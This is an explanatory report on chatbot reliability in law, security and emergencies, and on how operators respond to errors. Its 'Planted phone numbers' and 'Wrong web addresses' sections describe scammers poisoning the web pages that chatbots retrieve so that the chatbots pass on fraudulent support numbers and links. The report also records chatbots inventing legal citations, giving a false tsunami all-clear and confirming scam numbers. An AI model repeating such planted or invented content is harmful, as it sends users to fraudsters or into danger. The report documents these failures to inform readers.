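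Detectors are also very sensitive to their settings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on how it was set. The Stanford researchers calibrated their detectors on filings in which judges had found invented citations, because AI had almost certainly been used in those. With that calibration, more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026 showed signs of AI. This supports the claim that AI drafting has become common, though no single percentage is very reliable.

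A larger problem is that the 18% covers all complaints, including those that lawyers wrote. It shows that AI drafting has spread through the federal courts, but not that AI brought more laypeople into them. Shah and Levy acknowledge that they cannot identify a causal effect, because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, leaving no comparison group. They still call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion, which goes further than their evidence.

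The Georgetown response offers two other explanations. The first is debt, since people who fall behind on their bills get sued and can't pay for a lawyer. This fits the federal figures poorly, because self-represented defendants fell slightly in number while self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled. Hardship could still have left more plaintiffs unable to afford a lawyer. The second is political. In 2025 federal agencies dropped many of the consumer and civil rights cases they used to bring, so more people may have had to sue for themselves. That could explain part of the jump in 2025, but not the one in 2024.

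Cohen-Sasson's figures are also consistent with other causes. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards, so the increase accounts for roughly a third of recent filings. Yet in the categories he studied, the share of complaints with strong signs of AI rose by only about 10 percentage points. Either his test misses most AI use, which is quite possible, or something else brought in many of the new plaintiffs. A chatbot can also prompt a lawsuit without drafting any of it, by telling someone they have a claim. AI has probably contributed to the increase, but we don't know by how much.

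Court claims have also risen in Britain, where the role of AI is just as uncertain. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) reports a 30% rise in county court claims between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, but warns that this correlation does not show that AI was the cause, partly because the courts were also recovering from the pandemic.

### How an invented case reaches a judge

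An invented citation usually originates when a user asks a chatbot for cases that support their side. The chatbot can supply a plausible name, court and page number whether or not the case exists. A litigant without access to a legal database copies the citation into a court filing, and the opposing lawyer or the judge then tries to look it up.

Marcus's *The new public defender* describes a dispute between a family and a school board in which a self-represented woman cited 42 nonexistent authorities in her pleadings. The judge concluded that an AI program had made them up to suit the outcome she had asked for. Soliman's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* (2026) reports that a Missouri court fined a self-represented litigant $10,000 over briefs with AI-generated citations.

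Other litigants have benefited from using chatbots. Lynn White of Long Beach, California, had fallen behind on payments for her mobile home and lost an eviction case in which she had a court-appointed lawyer. Marcus reports that she handled the appeal herself, using ChatGPT and Perplexity to examine the judge's decisions, find case law and draft responses. She overturned the eviction notice and avoided more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent. She might have won without AI, but she couldn't afford another lawyer, so a chatbot may have been the best help she could get.

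Looking up every citation would prevent many of the failures, and Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points readers to free tools for doing so. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that a search can expose a case that does not exist or a name that does not match its reference. But someone has to read the judgment to catch a false quotation or a real case that doesn't support the argument, which is a lot to ask of a tenant whose hearing is days away.

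### How many cases courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions involving AI hallucinations. It held 2,334 cases in November 2026, when Robert (2026) interviewed him for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The most recent available split between laypeople and lawyers covers only the United States. It comes from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, which downloaded the list on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 US entries.

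| Who relied on the hallucinated material | US entries, 12 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Self-represented litigants | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Neither (experts, judges and others) | about 20 |

Lay ignorance can explain only part of the problem. Lawyers have training, databases and a licence to lose, yet they account for about two in five of the US entries.

Many entries in the database record only a warning, not a punishment. The database also doesn't measure how often AI-assisted filings go wrong. Charlotin says it doesn't track the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations. It omits invented cases that nobody checks or that a judge ignores without comment.

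Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The total is small beside the 41,490 self-represented cases in the federal courts in 2025 alone. New cases have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. This is plausible, since a chatbot that searches the web should cite fewer invented cases, but judges may also have stopped remarking on a familiar problem.

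### Advice instead of referral

Poor advice about a real law may do more damage than invented cases, which are easy to count. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily chatbots give legal advice. In most US states, someone without a law licence may explain the law in general, but applying it to a particular person's situation counts as unauthorised practice.

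The researchers collected 65 court decisions on unauthorised practice of law in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family cases. They rewrote each as a first-person account of the victim's problem, followed by three requests for the kind of help the court had reserved for lawyers. They put the prompts to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, which produced 26,910 responses.

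The models gave legal advice in 58.4% of their responses. The rate ranged from 20.3% for one of Meta's Llama models to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and newer models gave advice more often. For example, the rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 35.6 percentage points higher than for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Between the two releases, Anthropic removed legal advice from the list of hazards in the document that guides its models' behaviour. The two models also differ in other ways, so the policy change may not explain the whole gap.

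The chatbot suggested a lawyer or legal aid organisation in 81.0% of responses, but recommended one firmly in only 61.5%. Since 58.4% of responses gave advice, at least 39% must have given both advice and a referral. Referrals became less common after the first exchange, falling by a median of 12.6 points. Escher and colleagues report that newer models refer people less, but that trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

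These figures don't measure how often ordinary users get legal advice, because the researchers wrote the requests to draw it out and tested the models through programming interfaces, not consumer apps. Another language model labelled the responses, and it agreed only moderately with the human reviewers. More importantly, the figures count correct advice as well as wrong advice. A chatbot that scored zero would give no legal advice to people who couldn't afford a lawyer, including those it could have helped.

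There is less evidence on the quality of the advice. Four lawyers read ten conversations each and found advice that was incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous. Their main complaint was that the chatbots did not ask for essential facts, which is also a common fault in chatbots' medical advice. In immigration cases, the chatbots suggested steps that could have brought a migrant to the attention of officials seeking to deport them. Forty conversations are too few to estimate an error rate, and the lawyers did not compare the chatbots' advice with the help users would otherwise have had, which is often none.

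### Fines, disclosure and guidance

Judges have mostly been lenient with laypeople. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reported in March 2026 that US courts had imposed monetary sanctions on at least 24 self-represented litigants since the second half of 2023, more than half of them since December. Even if that number has since tripled, it would be less than a tenth of the 885 entries in October. The largest sanction exceeded $66,000. But Charlotin told Bloomberg Law that hallucinations are often only one factor, and that many of these litigants are also vexatious, meaning they sue persistently and without good grounds.

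In New York, judges dealt with false material in at least 13 cases in the year to February 2026, six of them involving self-represented litigants. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that judges were not imposing large fines on laypeople. This seems right for a first mistake. A heavy fine might scare people away from useful help, and it cannot deter them from inventing cases they believe are real.

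Other measures are preventive. Soliman reports that several federal judges have ordered self-represented litigants to disclose their use of AI and certify that their citations are accurate, and that some courts have banned generative AI altogether. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a general rule but decided against it. According to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026), the rule would have required lawyers and laypeople to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its output for accuracy.

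Requiring people to disclose AI use is a weak safeguard by itself, since courts can't reliably detect AI text and a truthful disclosure doesn't make a citation real. Florida's approach is better because it targets the citations themselves. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* reports that the state's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 so that people must verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist. The duty is the same whether the mistake came from a chatbot, a friend or an old textbook. The rule will work best where laypeople also have a free and simple way to check citations.

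English courts rely more on guidance. The judiciary of England and Wales first published advice on AI for its judges in December 2023. In its guidance, the judiciary recognises that a chatbot may be the only help some litigants have, and that they seldom have the skills to verify its answers. It suggests that judges who suspect a litigant has used one ask what checks the litigant made and remind them that they are responsible for what they submit. Separately, the High Court warned in a June 2025 ruling that lawyers who cite fake cases risk proceedings for contempt of court. Fewer cases involving AI errors have been recorded in Britain than in the United States. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 British cases by late October, including suspected ones.

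### Can the other side read the conversation?

A client can normally keep advice from a lawyer secret, even from a court. In the United States this protection is called attorney-client privilege, and Escher and colleagues point out that it does not cover a chatbot. A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, generally protects material that a party or its lawyer prepares for a lawsuit. In February 2026 two US courts reached different results on whether chatbot conversations are protected.

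In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled that a man facing fraud charges could not withhold documents he had created with Claude. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that its maker's privacy terms gave the man no good reason to expect confidentiality, and that his lawyers had not told him to use it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. He treated the material as work product and ChatGPT as a tool, so he did not consider her use of it a disclosure to her opponent.

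The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers and consulted Claude on his own initiative. But neither decision binds other courts, and the difference is hard for a layperson to anticipate. Someone who tells a chatbot about a workplace accident, including the part that was their own fault, may not know yet whether they will sue or hire a lawyer. The participant in the JUSTICE study who pasted in a solicitor's email took another risk, because sharing a confidential message from a lawyer with an outside company can weaken its legal protection.

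### People who never file anything

Fines, certificates and citation rules apply only to people who submit papers to a court. Many of the problems in the JUSTICE conversations, such as refunds, deposits and quarrels with neighbours, usually end without a lawsuit. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that the landlord may keep the deposit, and the tenant gives up, no judge will see the mistake. The same is true of a worker who resigns on bad advice or misses the deadline for a claim.

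Even for people who do go to court, the rules deal mainly with citations, so they would not catch a chatbot answer that described a real law correctly but missed that it did not apply to the user. For people who stay out of court, the main safeguards are the chatbot's own warnings and whatever other help they find. OpenAI's current chat model suggested outside help in only 38.8% of its responses in the audit, the lowest rate of the 23. JUSTICE's finding that 94% of users had consulted at least one other source is more encouraging, but a search engine or a relative may not correct a legal error. The researchers plan follow-up interviews to learn whether people acted on what the chatbots told them and how their disputes turned out.

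## Can people rely on chatbots for personal security and in emergencies?

The best chatbots answer general security questions well and recognise most scam messages. Relying on them for a bank's web address or phone number is riskier, and they can be dangerously wrong about a disaster in progress. The evidence on security and emergencies is thinner than that on health and law. Much of it comes from companies that sell fraud protection or from news reports of single incidents, and very little of it covers what people did with the answers.

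### Security advice and scam messages

For *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), Kim, Wu and colleagues searched a public archive of real chatbot conversations and found 14,727 prompts about digital security and privacy. They read 450 of these, spread evenly over nine topics. In a third of the prompts they read, users asked for general knowledge, and in about 12% they asked for help with protection, such as whether a shopping app was safe.

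The researchers then put 270 requests for advice to five models, ten times each. GPT-5.5's answers were good on average for 98% of the requests, compared with 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 91% for Claude Opus 4.7. Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, which anyone can download, did worse, at 77% and 47%. In one case, Llama 4 Scout mistook "dox" (to publish someone's private details) for the antibiotic doxycycline.

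The three leading models scored the answers, including their own, against checklists that the researchers had reviewed. Two of them rated their own answers highest, so the small differences at the top mean little, but the gap between the three and Llama 4 is too large for self-scoring to explain. Even good answers sometimes conflicted. Claude was asked in separate runs whether HTTPS (the encryption behind a browser's padlock symbol) makes a site safe. One answer was that HTTPS also confirms the site's domain, and the other was that it guarantees only encryption, yet both scored at least 9 out of 10.

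*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) tested whether four models could identify 175,430 scam texts that people had posted on Reddit. The prompt allowed only "SCAM" or "NOT SCAM" as an answer. Llama 3.3 missed 6.9% of the scams and wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless messages. GPT-5 missed 18.8%, and its programming interface rejected nearly 4% because of content such as profanity. A Mistral model trained to detect fraud flagged 60.2% of the harmless messages, which would make its warnings almost useless.

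The researchers concluded that none of the models was ready for deployment, because spam filters normally keep both kinds of error below 1%. That standard is fair for a filter that runs unattended on every message. Someone checking a single text needs less accuracy, and a tool that catches 81% to 93% of scams could help a person who would otherwise guess. But people usually ask because they are already suspicious. A wrong "not a scam" can lead them to abandon a correct first judgement, which is the over-reliance that RSR measures.

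The models did well on fake postal and toll notices, which follow a few templates. They did worst on "wrong number" scams, in which a stranger starts a friendly chat, apparently by mistake, and asks for money much later. The first message may contain nothing suspicious. A chatbot could say so and explain what to watch for in a full reply, but the test allowed only one-word answers. The test may also understate how often the models raise false alarms, because its harmless messages came from general conversations, which look much less like scams than real bank alerts or delivery notices do.

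Chatbots can also spread official advice. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has warned for years about criminals who pose as its staff. The agency calls it encouraging that popular chatbots now use its guidance to correctly answer questions such as "Will the FTC threaten me?"

### Wrong web addresses

In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands. The prompts were worded like ordinary requests, such as one from a user who had lost a bookmark. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the answers contained 97 different domains. The right brand owned 64, another 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses.

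Netcraft concluded from this that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand does not own. That doesn't follow, because the company counted each domain once, however often the models gave it. If a model gave a bank's real address 50 times and an invented one once, the count would be one right and one wrong. None of the 33 wrong domains was a working scam site, though a criminal could have registered an unclaimed one and waited for visitors. The models did worse on credit unions and regional banks than on global brands, which is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument that models invent facts that were rare in their training text.

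Chatbots that search the web can look up addresses instead of inventing them, but they can also pick up fraudulent ones. Netcraft tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in June 2026, again asking about login pages for large banks and retailers. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* counts 2,905 answers with 20,706 links, and 1.7% of the answers (about 49) contained a link to a site that attackers controlled. In one Copilot answer, the first link was a fake Wells Fargo login page. Perplexity returned the most malicious links.

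The 34% and 1.7% figures measure different things, so the fall between them does not show an improvement. The first is a share of domains, nearly all of them inactive, and the second is a share of answers with a live threat. One answer in 60 is a high rate for bank logins, though it would be low for trivia. However, the average answer contained seven links, so a user could easily have clicked a safe one. Netcraft also sells a service that removes fake sites. It gives no matching figure for an ordinary search engine, so its test can't show whether people would be safer without the chatbot.

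### Planted phone numbers

Chatbots can wrongly confirm that a scammer's phone number is legitimate. Willison (2024) recounts how a man searched Google for Facebook's support line and found a number that looked suspicious. He asked the chatbot made by Meta, Facebook's parent company, whether the number was a Facebook help line. The chatbot replied that it was "indeed a legitimate Facebook support number", and he fell for the scam.

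That answer was a hallucination. Scammers have since learned to supply the false information themselves. Qi Deng, a researcher at the AI security company Aurascape, said in December 2025 that "attackers are quietly rewriting the web that AI systems read." The scammers put a phone number on many web pages next to an airline's name and phrases that customers are likely to type, such as "reservations line". When someone asks a chatbot how to call the airline, it searches the web, retrieves some of these pages and uses them to write its answer. The user may never see the odd web address that would have revealed the source.

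Deng's team found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, gave several fraudulent phone numbers for the airline Emirates, along with booking instructions. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* reports that scammers had planted numbers on hacked websites, in YouTube videos and in Yelp reviews. Another security firm, CYJAX, found more than 154 fake support pages for 14 airlines, all on the same free hosting service. Planting false information can take very little effort. According to Netcraft, a journalist used one page on his own website in February 2026 to get several search products to name him the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs.

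Some people have lost money. According to Frank on Fraud, Alex Rivlin called a false number and reached a man who knew his exact pickup location and quoted accurate prices. Rivlin gave his card details and found fraudulent charges the next morning. The OECD incident database entry *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) also mentions financial losses, but it gives no amounts and its summary was written by AI.

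In other cases the chatbot's role is uncertain. Tech Edition (2025) reports that a 65-year-old man lost more than $3,000 after searching Google for the call centre of Swiggy, an Indian delivery company that has no customer phone line. Google's AI Mode did list numbers for Swiggy when asked, but an ordinary search result may have misled him. Scammers were exploiting such searches well before chatbots. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scam Advertisements On Google Search* (2022) reports at least 15 victims of fake bank hotlines in search advertisements, with losses of at least $495,000 in about two months.

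Nobody has a good estimate of how often chatbots give out scammers' numbers. Gizmodo repeated some of Aurascape's queries and could not reproduce the false numbers, perhaps because the companies had fixed them or because answers vary. The marketing agency Seer Interactive tried 178 questions on seven AI tools and published the results as *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*. But an incorrect number is usually just out of date or for the wrong department, and calling it wastes a few minutes.

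### A tsunami and a shooting

On 29 July 2025 a powerful earthquake off the Russian coast set off tsunami alerts around the Pacific. Authorities issued Hawaii's warning at 2.43 p.m., hours before the first waves arrived. People on the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, for news. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) quotes one reply: "No impacts occurred – Hawaii is safe." *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) adds that Grok wrongly told users the alerts were over. Minutes after one false reply, it correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center did not downgrade the warning to an advisory until 10.38 p.m., according to the Hawaii Tourism Authority.

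Google's AI Overviews reportedly gave wrong information about the warnings too. One critic had forced a summary to appear by adding "+ai" to the search, so others may not have seen the same text. It isn't clear how many people read Grok's false replies, or whether anyone stayed near the shore because of them. Slashdot notes that the danger passed without major damage. Had the waves been larger, a false all-clear during evacuations could have killed people.

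Grok also failed after the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025. News footage showed a bystander struggling with an armed man, apparently trying to disarm him, and people asked chatbots for context and updates. IBTimes UK's *Grok Gets Bondi Beach Shooting Wrong*, citing The Verge, reports that Grok repeatedly spread false information. How many people saw it and what harm it did are again unknown. Mistakes about an attack can also endanger people who never used the chatbot, for instance if it names the wrong man as the gunman.

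Language models have difficulty with recent events because their training ended months earlier, so they must rely on a live search. In the first hours after an event, the most popular material is often false. Beaty describes AI-generated tsunami videos with millions of views, and AAP's *Tsunami images test truth after Russian earthquake* traces a Facebook clip with more than 15 million views to a South African beach in 2017. In a war, each side also has reasons to plant false accounts.

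Even accurate sources go out of date quickly. Russia, Japan and the United States each downgraded their own warnings, so a statement that was true for one coast could be false for another, or false an hour later. A careful adviser would often have to say "I don't know, check the official warning". If Kalai and colleagues are right about why models guess, chatbots will probably say this too rarely.

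### The broadcasters' test

The largest test of chatbots on current affairs covers news in general rather than emergencies. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and other members to examine ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In June and July 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, collected more than 3,000 answers to common questions such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" Journalists then judged the answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to the German broadcaster DW.

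| Result | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Some problem | 81% |
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| Major accuracy problem | 20% |

Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports that, on the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the first BBC study to 37%.

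For someone deciding whether to leave home, the 20% figure matters more than the 45%, because a correct instruction with a missing citation is still correct. The broadcasters marked the answers themselves, and they compete with chatbots for audiences. Hiding the assistants' names made the comparison between products fairer, but it could not correct for any tendency to mark all AI answers harshly. But many of the questions were about topics that reporters had already covered at length, so the error rate in the first hour of a disaster might be higher. A companion guide from the EBU and BBC lists two faults that would be especially harmful then: an over-confident tone and answers that change with the wording of the question, including through sycophancy.

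These findings all describe models from mid-2025, and the EBU does not seem to have published a newer round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows the EBU still relying on the same figures in July 2026, when it called for enforceable accountability from AI companies. The EBU has also pressed European and national regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, but it cannot compel anyone to act.

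### Official warnings

Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, responded quickly to Netcraft's first test. Its *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025), dated 3 July, told the public that criminals were writing pages designed to appear in AI answers. The notice's counter shows 623 views.

Other official alerts about AI and fraud deal with a different danger, criminals who use AI to deceive people directly. The Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Reissues AI Scams Consumer Alert* (2026), for example, is about cloned voices and fake videos. After the tsunami, public debate in Hawaii turned to roads. Straight Arrow News' *Officials, experts grapple with how to improve tsunami warning issues in July* describes complaints about evacuation bottlenecks in Hilo and calls for better coordination between agencies.

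Neither the FTC nor the Singapore police appears to have issued a warning specifically about phone numbers supplied by AI. They may not need to, because their older advice mostly still works. In April 2025, the FTC told consumers not to assume that a phone number in search results is genuine, and to type the company's web address into the browser or call the number printed on a bill (FTC, 2025). This protects people whether the false number came from an advertisement or a chatbot. The FTC also recommended scrolling past the advertisements to find contact details in the unpaid results, but this is poor protection against planted numbers, because the hacked sites and fake support pages that mislead chatbots can appear there too.

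## How have the operators of chatbots responded to reported errors?

Companies and public bodies that run chatbots have usually responded to reported errors by strengthening a warning, changing the particular answer or promising to improve. There is little public evidence that they have fixed the weaknesses behind the errors, and outsiders often can't check whether they have.

An operator can change what its chatbot tells people by blocking a question so that it gets no AI answer, rewriting the chatbot's hidden instructions, restricting the web pages it may search, or training the model further. Blocking is quick, but people who word the question differently may still get the bad answer. Further training can improve answers to questions nobody has reported yet, but it takes longer and may worsen answers that were fine before.

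### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, promising that it could analyse medical records and data from wellness apps and wearable devices. Perrone (2026) reports in *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot* that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both say their health products are not for diagnosis. Yet many people already use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms. A product that reads a person's medical records and gives personal recommendations will attract more such questions despite these disclaimers.

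Reports of errors in ChatGPT Health began in its first month. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes how Washington Post columnist Fowler asked the chatbot to grade his heart health and got an F. The answer mentioned that the grade was based only on his Apple Watch data and that adding his medical records would make it more useful. When he uploaded them, the grade rose to a D. MedCity News attributes the bad grades partly to the watch's estimate of how much oxygen his body can use during exercise, which seems unreliable. Anthropic's Claude did little better. This is only one man's experience, but it suggests that giving a chatbot more data doesn't ensure that it weighs each measurement correctly.

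After the Mount Sinai team published its 52% under-triage figure for ChatGPT Health in February, OpenAI said that it welcomed independent research, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that it was continually updating the model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues later gave the objection about typical use some support by showing that the answer format affects the results. But that objection doesn't explain why messages directing suicidal users to a crisis line appeared less reliably when the danger was greater. Continual updates also offer little reassurance unless someone runs the same cases before and after an update and publishes both results.

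In July 2026 OpenAI announced Health in ChatGPT, which CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* describes as a dedicated space for sharing medical records. The records could supply facts that users leave out, as people in the Oxford experiment often did. They would help less in an emergency because they wouldn't include symptoms that had just begun, such as a new headache.

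### Google's search summaries

People see Google's AI Overviews even if they never chose to consult a chatbot. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that some of them gave misleading health information. One listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for factors such as age and sex, so a person with serious liver disease might have concluded their results were fine.

Google then removed the summaries for two questions about the normal range for liver tests. The Guardian found that slightly different searches, such as one using the test's abbreviation, still produced a summary. Google would not comment on individual removals but said it makes broad improvements when summaries lack context.

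Removing the summaries was a sensible first step, because users could still read the ordinary search results, and a missing summary is safer than a misleading one. But some searches still produced summaries, which suggests that Google had removed them only for particular phrases, not for the whole subject, and someone reading blood test results cannot know which phrases those are.

### Policies, referrals and disclaimers

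Companies also try to limit their responsibility through usage policies. In October 2025 OpenAI published a revised policy against using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is involved. Some people thought this meant ChatGPT would stop answering health questions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI work, denied this and said the model's behaviour had not changed. The policy restricts what customers may do with the chatbot, so it is a poor guide to what the chatbot will answer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health about ten weeks after publishing the policy.

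In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models from eight developers on mental health questions and found that 85% of responses recommended consulting a professional, but only 11% included a disclaimer about AI or medical advice. The researchers wrote 19 cases, covering conditions such as depression, anorexia and ordinary grief, in three versions: a clinician's notes about a patient, a caregiver's account of a loved one and a person's own message. They paired each version with each of five questions, such as whether the model would recommend any medication, and sent every combination to every model three times, collecting 35,055 responses.

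The low rate of disclaimers isn't necessarily a problem. Someone who has been depressed for four months can act on a suggestion to see a doctor, but learns nothing new from "I am an AI, not a doctor." Experiments have also produced little evidence that general warnings help people catch errors.

The 85% figure includes replies to clinicians, who have less need of a referral. A third of the prompts were written from a clinician's point of view. Even if every reply to those prompts had recommended a professional, the rate for caregivers and patients would be about 77%. The true rate for lay users is probably higher, because Flathers and colleagues found that many models' replies to clinicians read like a consultation between colleagues, while lay people got simpler, more hedged advice.

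An answer can include a referral and still give unsound advice. When asked about a specific type of treatment, the models more often suggested options they had rated below zero for the same case, usually with conditions. Some referrals in the legal audit by Escher and colleagues were also half-hearted.

Consumer products may display more warnings than these figures include. Flathers and colleagues used programming interfaces and sent no hidden instructions, so they did not count any permanent notice an app shows beneath its text box.

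In Tiller's audit of health answers, Gemini included a caveat or disclaimer recommending a medical expert in 44 of its 50 answers, but ChatGPT did so in only 28, according to eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*. The five chatbots together did so in 179 of 250 answers, or 72%. Grok had the highest share of highly problematic answers but gave such advice in 37, more than ChatGPT, so frequent referrals are a poor sign of an accurate chatbot.

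Explicit medical disclaimers have become much rarer since 2022. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found them in 26.3% of answers from language models released in 2022 and in just under 1% from those released in 2025. The 11% in the 2026 audit doesn't show that disclaimers are returning, because that audit covered only mental health and counted disclaimers differently. Companies may have dropped disclaimers because users find them annoying or because newer models make fewer mistakes.

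### New York City's business chatbot

The record of how New York City handled its faulty chatbot is longer. Mayor Eric Adams's administration announced a pilot of the chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners deal with city government. The announcement, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023), also introduced the city's plan for evaluating AI tools and protecting people from their risks.

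Officials knew that such a chatbot could give wrong answers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active despite widespread evidence* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, as saying "That can't happen to government" about an Air Canada chatbot that was the subject of a lawsuit after it misinformed a customer about bereavement refunds.

In March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and The City, reported that New York City's chatbot was giving incorrect legal advice. Vice's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot* summarises some of the answers they found, including advice to landlords on discriminating against tenants with Section 8 housing assistance (a federal rent subsidy) and a claim that employers could legally take a share of their workers' tips. A business owner who followed such advice could have unknowingly broken the law.

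Adams said he had passed the story to his team and told them to fix the problems. In April 2024, Offenhartz reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city had left the chatbot online. The most visible change was a new notice on its page. The earlier one had warned that the chatbot might "occasionally" produce incorrect, harmful or biased content. According to The City's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024), the new one called it "a beta product", told users to double-check its information and warned them not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. The chatbot was still encouraging illegal behaviour after the notice changed.

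The new notice was franker, and its advice to follow the links was useful. But business owners consult a city chatbot mainly to find out what the law requires. An owner who doesn't know the law on tips can't tell which answers need checking, so they would have to check them all, and then they might as well start with the city's website.

Almost two years later, an audit by the New York City Comptroller (2026) concluded that the chatbot appeared unable to provide accurate or consistent information. The audit covered MyCity, the wider project to put city services in one place, and found that the city had managed it poorly. MyCity had cost $100 million by then, though the chatbot accounted for very little of that.

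Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor on 1 January 2026, announced that month that he would end the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business* reports that he was speaking at a press conference about a $12 billion budget gap, and that Adams defended the chatbot, saying improvements would have made it the best of its kind. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that on 30 January the city had no date for taking it down, but Vice describes it as already gone.

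Closing the chatbot stopped the errors, but that took a new mayor and a budget crisis, and came about 22 months after the first reports. Mamdani acknowledged that the saving was trivial compared with the deficit. No one knows how many owners acted on the bad advice in the meantime, or how many got a correct answer they would not have found otherwise.

### America.gov

The White House launched a much larger public chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. It uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok to answer questions about the federal government. Legum (2026) explains in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that the chatbot bases its answers on official sources but is not yet connected to the agencies' own services.

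On the same day, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a summit of his "Make America Healthy Again" movement that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Perrone (2026) reports in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* that he also said AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" by letting them check medical advice for themselves. Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, replied that Kennedy misunderstood the technology, because chatbots draw on the medical literature and so repeat the expertise he wants people to question. A spokesperson for Kennedy's department said Emanuel was describing "one narrow use" of AI. She described Kennedy's aim more mildly, as helping people understand their health data and make better decisions with their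 doctors.

Kennedy was right that patients can benefit from a second opinion, but evidence from people using chatbots, such as the Oxford experiment, doesn't support such a strong claim.

America.gov is also badly suited to checking what health officials say. Its answers are supposed to come "only from official government sources", and Gounder notes in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. Limiting a chatbot to official sources should reduce invented claims, but if one of those agencies publishes something false, the chatbot can quote it accurately and still mislead the user.

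Gounder, a doctor and medical correspondent for CBS News, asked the chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects. Her results, published on 30 September, included both correct and incorrect answers. Her test is a useful early check, but 37 questions chosen by one doctor can't establish how often the chatbot would mislead the public.

The best-documented changes to America.gov's answers concern politics, and the original answers were correct. On its first day, the chatbot contradicted President Trump's false claims about the 2020 election. Lotz (2026) reports in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that when she asked it at about 9.15 the next morning who had won, it refused to give "political commentary, including election results". It also refused to answer an editor in New Jersey, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won. By the time Lotz published her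 article that afternoon, she was again getting answers similar to those from the first day.

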